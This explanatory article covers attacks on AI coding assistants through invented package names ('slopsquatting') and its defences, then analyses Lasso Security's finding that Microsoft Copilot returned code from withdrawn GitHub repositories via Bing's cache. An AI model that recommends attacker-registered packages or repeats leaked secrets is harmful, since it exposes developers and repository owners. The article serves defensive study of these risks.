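Registries can't reasonably block every package name a model might invent, since models invented more than 200,000 in one study. Blocking only the names that several leading models invent would be far easier and would remove the ones that reach the most people, though a legitimate developer may occasionally want to use one.

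Spracklen and colleagues told OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral about their findings, and all four said only that they would consider the research for future models. The researchers also retrained a small DeepSeek model on examples with only real packages. This cut the rate at which it invented packages from 16% to under 3%, but halved its score on a standard programming test.

### Is it enough to check that a package exists?

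Checking that a package exists does not protect against this attack, because the attacker registers the name the model invented. The check catches an invented name only while nobody has registered it, and the installation would fail then anyway. Dror's general advice to check a model's output has the same problem, since a harmless answer can become dangerous later if an attacker registers a package it names.

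A model can also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. The package that does this is "tabula-py", while "tabula" formats text tables and had its last release in 2012.

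Besides looking up an unfamiliar package's name, Lanyado advises developers to check its community, maintenance record, known vulnerabilities and publication date, and to scan it before using it in a product. These checks are worth making, but Lanyado's experiment shows that popularity is a poor sign of safety. After three months, the empty package huggingface-cli had 30,000 downloads and a recommendation from an Alibaba project. Its recent publication date would have been a better warning.

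The publisher is probably the best thing to check. Aikido recommends verifying a package's publisher as well as its name. This would have exposed huggingface-cli immediately, because Hugging Face hadn't published it. Developers can also take the install command from the project's official site instead of a chatbot. This is safer but not perfect, as the unclaimed names on those 120 domains show.

Few people will do all this for every package, and an agent may install dozens without asking. Some of the work can be automated. Raj and Sahu built a tool that looks a name up on PyPI and then judges the package by its name and registry record. A simple rule using two features did as well as their trained classifier. A company can go further and allow only packages on an approved list. Spracklen and colleagues call such lists blunt and note that they need constant updating, but they are worth the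 inconvenience for agents that install software unattended, because a newly registered malicious package wouldn't be on the list.

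## How could Copilot return GitHub repositories that were no longer public?

Bing had copied the repositories' pages while they were public, and Microsoft Copilot could still draw on those copies after the owners made the repositories private or deleted them. Copilot never accessed the private repositories themselves. Lasso demonstrated the problem on individual examples and found copies of 20,580 withdrawn repositories in Bing's cache, but it's unknown how many of those Copilot would have reproduced.

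### How Lasso found its own code in Copilot

In August 2024, Lasso's researchers saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. Zachary Horton wrote the post, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1174* (2025). When Lasso looked up the repository, GitHub returned a 404 ("not found") error, but Bing still listed the repository's pages, so it must have been public at some point.

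Lasso then asked ChatGPT about the repository many times. ChatGPT kept replying that it had no direct access to the data, and it generated hypothetical contents based on the repository's name. ChatGPT used Bing for its web searches, which explains how it could detect that the repository existed. Lasso never reproduced the leak that Horton described and found no evidence that OpenAI had trained on private code.

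Next, Lasso searched Bing for its own repositories and found one called "lassollm" that was supposed to be private. Somebody at Lasso had briefly made it public by mistake. ChatGPT could again confirm only that the repository existed, but Copilot returned data from the time when the repository was public.

The best evidence in the study comes from Lasso's own repository, because Lasso knew what code was in it. A language model can write convincing code for a repository it has never seen, and an outsider would have trouble telling that code from the original.

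### From a public page to Copilot's answer

Microsoft's Bingbot program visits public web pages, and Bing adds them to the index it searches when someone types a query. Bing also kept a copy of each page as Bingbot had found it. Until late 2024, anyone could open that copy by clicking a small arrow beside the search result. The copies were at cc.bingj.com, a web address Microsoft owns.

Making a repository private doesn't affect Bing's copy, which remains until Bing updates or deletes it. So Copilot could still retrieve the old text when someone asked about the repository.

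Lasso inferred the last step from the outside, writing only that Copilot was "seemingly" retrieving a cached snapshot. This is a good inference because GitHub was no longer supplying the code, Bing still had the pages, and the contents dated from the public period. Training is a much less likely explanation, since a model would have to have been trained on a briefly public file and then reproduce it accurately.

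Microsoft's *Evolving role of the index* has since stated that "grounding", its term for basing an AI system's answer on retrieved information, uses the same crawlers as ordinary search. This helps explain how a page could disappear from public view and still reach Copilot.

### What Lasso counted

Lasso wanted to know how many other repositories had left copies behind. It used GitHub Archive, a project that records public activity on GitHub, to list every repository that had been public at some point in 2024 and belonged to an organisation's account. It then tried to open each one. A 404 error meant the owner had deleted the repository or made it private. For each missing repository, Lasso searched Bing, extracted any cached pages, and scanned them for passwords, keys and the names of internal packages.

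Lasso Security reported finding copies of 20,580 repositories from 16,290 organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Intel, PayPal, IBM and Tencent. The copies contained more than 300 tokens, keys and other secrets for services such as GitHub, Hugging Face and OpenAI. They also contained the names of more than 100 internal Python and Node.js packages, which an attacker could try to use for dependency confusion.

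All of these figures come from what Bing had cached, not from what Copilot returned. Lasso does not report testing each of the 20,580 repositories in Copilot, so the phrase "exposed in Microsoft Copilot" in the press release's title is an extrapolation from the examples. It's a reasonable one, since Copilot returned Lasso's own code.

The press release is imprecise in other ways too. It refers throughout to private repositories, although some of the 20,580 may have been deleted, and all had once been public. It also says that "entire confidential archives" were exposed, but a cached page is a copy of one web page, and a repository's files are spread over many pages. Lasso doesn't report how many repositories it recovered whole.

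The 16,290 organisations may not all be companies either, because any group can open an organisation account on GitHub. Secrets were also fairly rare. Even if each of the roughly 300 came from a different repository, only about 1.5% of the repositories would have contained one.

That is still several hundred secrets, and Lasso Security says some of the credentials allowed unauthorised access to companies' systems. It gives no example, and doesn't explain in the longer post whether or how anyone tested them. Lanyado's 2023 study of Hugging Face tokens offered stronger evidence because it checked every token. The package figure covers packages that the post says "could be vulnerable" to dependency confusion, though the press release calls them vulnerable. Whether an attack would work depends on how each company's build system chooses between its own packages and public ones.

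The survey probably undercounts in other respects, because it left out personal accounts, repositories that had gone private before 2024, and copies not made by Bing.

### Microsoft removes the links

Lasso reported the issue to Microsoft in November 2024. It also contacted the affected organisations and advised them to replace or cancel any compromised keys. Lasso says Microsoft classified the issue as low severity, citing its "low impact", and considered the caching behaviour acceptable. But within two weeks, Bing's links to cached pages were gone and nobody could open cc.bingj.com. The press release instead dates the restriction on public access to January 2025.

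Microsoft's own announcement fits the earlier date better. Neowin's *Microsoft follows Google's footsteps, removes cache links from Bing search results* (2024) reported that on December 11, 2024, Bing's webmaster team wrote on X that it had removed the links that week. That would be about two weeks after a report made in late November. Microsoft may have closed the web address later, in January, but according to Lasso's post, both changes happened in the same two weeks.

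The webmaster team said that the internet had become more reliable and that many pages "aren't optimized for cache viewing". It did not mention Lasso or security. Microsoft had also been considering the change since long before Lasso's report. Google dropped its own cache links in February 2024, and Search Engine Land's *Bing Search tests removing cache link* reported Bing testing the same change a couple of months later. Schwartz wrote in *Bing officially removes cache link from search results* that the final removal followed many months of testing. Lasso's post makes the removal look like a response to its report. The report may have hurried Microsoft along, but the public record doesn't establish that it prompted the removal.

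Microsoft had a case for the low rating. The owners had published the pages themselves, search engines routinely copy public pages, and Copilot didn't bypass any password or permission. But some of the pages contained credentials, and a 404 error clearly signals that a page is gone. Some delay is unavoidable because Bing has to revisit a page to detect the error. It is harder to excuse continuing to supply the old copy to Copilot after a researcher has pointed out the problem.

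### Why the fix was only partial

The cached pages still appeared in Bing's search results after the links had gone, which suggested to Lasso that Microsoft had hidden the data without deleting it. On January 14, 2025, Lasso asked Copilot about a repository that was no longer on GitHub, and Copilot returned code from it. CTech wrote that Microsoft's change was "effectively mitigating further exposure", but this was wrong about Copilot, which could still give people the contents of copies they could no longer open.

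The change also disadvantaged repository owners, because the arrow in Bing's results had let them see exactly what Bing had kept. Microsoft pointed site owners to an inspection tool instead, but the site here is github.com, so the tool helps GitHub and not a company that has a repository there.

Whether Copilot can still return such copies is unclear. Lasso is not known to have repeated the test after January 2025, and Microsoft is not known to have announced that Copilot can no longer return the copies. An AI Incident Database entry created in August 2025 described the mitigations as only partial, but it relied on Lasso's account.

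Microsoft has since explained how websites can keep material out of Copilot's answers. Search Engine Journal reported in February 2026 that Copilot can't use a page tagged NOARCHIVE, and can use only the address, title and a short extract of a page tagged NOCACHE. GitHub controls the underlying code of its pages, where these tags go, so it could add them to every public repository. But that would make Copilot much less useful to the many developers who want people to find their work.

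Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* (2025) points to a more direct option for owners, a tool for requesting the removal of a page or an outdated cached copy when the original is already gone. Microsoft doesn't specify there whether a successful request also stops Copilot from using the text.

Other assistants could have the same problem. Microsoft's *Elevating the Role of Grounding on the AI Web* claims that Microsoft's grounding powers nearly every major AI assistant. But ChatGPT used Bing in 2024 and returned none of Lasso's code, so sharing a search engine isn't enough to cause a leak. The risk also depends on how much of the stored page the search engine passes to the assistant.

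Microsoft has its own reason to clear out old copies. In its account of grounding, it warns that stale facts can directly produce wrong answers and that a system should sometimes decline to answer when its evidence is stale. But this concern is about accuracy, and a password from a withdrawn repository may still be accurate, which is why Copilot shouldn't repeat it.

### The confusion with GitHub Copilot

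Microsoft sells several products called Copilot, and people soon confused the one Lasso had tested with GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant. Lasso contributed to this. Two days after the press release, Lasso's *Warning for Developers* (2025) described the news as being about GitHub Copilot. (The same short text presents the video as an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so it probably didn't get much checking.)

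The mistake leads owners to the wrong remedy, because changing a setting in GitHub Copilot does not affect a page that Bing has already copied.

GitHub Copilot uses retrieval. When a developer starts a chat about a repository, Copilot builds a searchable index of the code to answer questions about it, and GitHub says it doesn't train models on that index. GitHub's policy on training has changed since Lasso's study. Under its *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), from April 24, 2026 GitHub trains on what users of its individual plans type into Copilot, Copilot's responses, and the surrounding code, unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. Some private code could reach a model this way, through a developer's use of the assistant rather than through Bing's cache.

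### Does the finding support Dror's lesson?

Dror warned that any data leaving a company's network, even if public only briefly, can become "permanently accessible". He added that some of it "may not be visible through traditional web searches", but that Copilot and similar tools still "retain and expose it".

Lasso's tests support the addition best. It describes what happened in January 2025, when Copilot could still use pages that Microsoft had closed to the public.

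The rest goes further than the evidence. Lasso's own repository was public only briefly, which shows that brief exposure can be enough. But a crawler has to visit during that time. Lasso doesn't report how many withdrawn repositories it looked for in Bing without finding a copy, so we can't tell whether Bing kept most of them or a small fraction. The survey also didn't measure how long each repository had been public.

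Lasso's observations support the word "permanently" even less. The survey covered repositories that had been public in 2024, and the last test was in January 2025, so the study shows copies surviving for months at most. Search engines replace and delete copies, and Microsoft accepts requests to remove them.

Dror's phrase about data "leaving their network" is also very broad. It covers data that an employee emails to a supplier or uploads to a cloud service under contract. Lasso tested pages that anyone on the internet could open, so its results aren't evidence about either case.

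Unlike Dror, Lasso Security also says in its version of the lesson that exposed data is likely to be used for training. This is the weakest point of Lasso's version, because Lasso did not test whether such data was used for training. It introduces its advice by describing companies that resort to "dark patterns", or deceptive practices, in a race for training data, but it had found a search engine keeping old copies of web pages.

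### Why the cautious rule is still right

Even so, companies should follow Dror's rule for passwords and keys. The best reasons come from other people's work.

Copies can end up in many places besides Bing. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that deleted material may survive in other users' clones and forks (their own copies of the project) and in cached views on GitHub. The owner can't delete the material from somebody else's clone.

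Public code also gets into training data. In March 2024, some developers found code from their private repositories in The Stack, a large collection of code for training AI models. In *Reviewing your history of public GitHub repositories using ClickHouse*, Willison thought it far more likely that the repositories had once been public and that Software Heritage, a project that archives source code, had copied them then. The accusation and its probable explanation were much like those in Horton's case, except that this time the code was in a training set.

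Truffle Security searched Common Crawl, an enormous archive of web pages that AI developers often train on, and found about 12,000 keys and passwords that still worked (SANS, 2025). This doesn't mean that a model would recite them, but anybody can download the archive and look for them.

Another reason to replace an exposed key is that doing so is usually quick. An owner who leaves it alone assumes that no stranger, crawler or archive visited while the repository was public, and has no way to check all of them. Replacing the key makes every copy of the old one useless at once, whether Copilot got the page from a cache or from training. Making the repository private leaves those copies usable, and relying on that step alone is the mistake that Lasso's finding illustrates most clearly.

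Companies can also look for exposures they have forgotten. GitHub's security log seemed to go back only six months when Willison checked it, so he built a free tool that searches GitHub Archive for repositories that were once public. Lasso started from the same kind of record.

Source code and business documents are harder to deal with because nobody can cancel them. The word "permanently" could do some harm here if an owner takes it to mean that asking for removal is pointless. Removing a copy from Bing won't recover what strangers have already downloaded, but fewer people will be able to find it afterward.

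### Lasso's other advice

Dror's lesson is the first of the post's four takeaways. The second is that language models are a new route for leaks, because "just a single prompt" could show sensitive data to a wide audience. This is partly true, since asking a chatbot takes less skill than searching for cached pages, and after December 2024 Copilot could reach copies that people couldn't. But most of the exposure in the study was an old search-engine problem. Before December 2024, the same pages were one click away in Bing, and Lasso used the cache, not Copilot, to collect 20,580 repositories.

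The third is about permissions, and it's the most useful for anyone building a system that answers questions from stored documents. Lasso advises builders to make sure that users can see only what they are authorised to see, and to track what the system indexes and retrieves. In the Copilot case, Bing copied the pages while they were public, so a permission check at that moment would have passed. The system needs to check again when it answers, or delete its copy when the original disappears.

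The last takeaway is to take basic precautions, such as confirming that private repositories are private and keeping secrets out of code. This would have prevented Lasso's own mistake. To avoid dependency confusion, Lasso also recommends using official registries such as PyPI and npm "for private packages". A company that followed this literally could publish its internal code, because everything on PyPI is public. Lasso may have meant that a company should register empty packages there under its internal names, so that an attacker can't take them. A company can also set its build system to fetch internal packages only from its own registry, which protects it even if the names have leaked.
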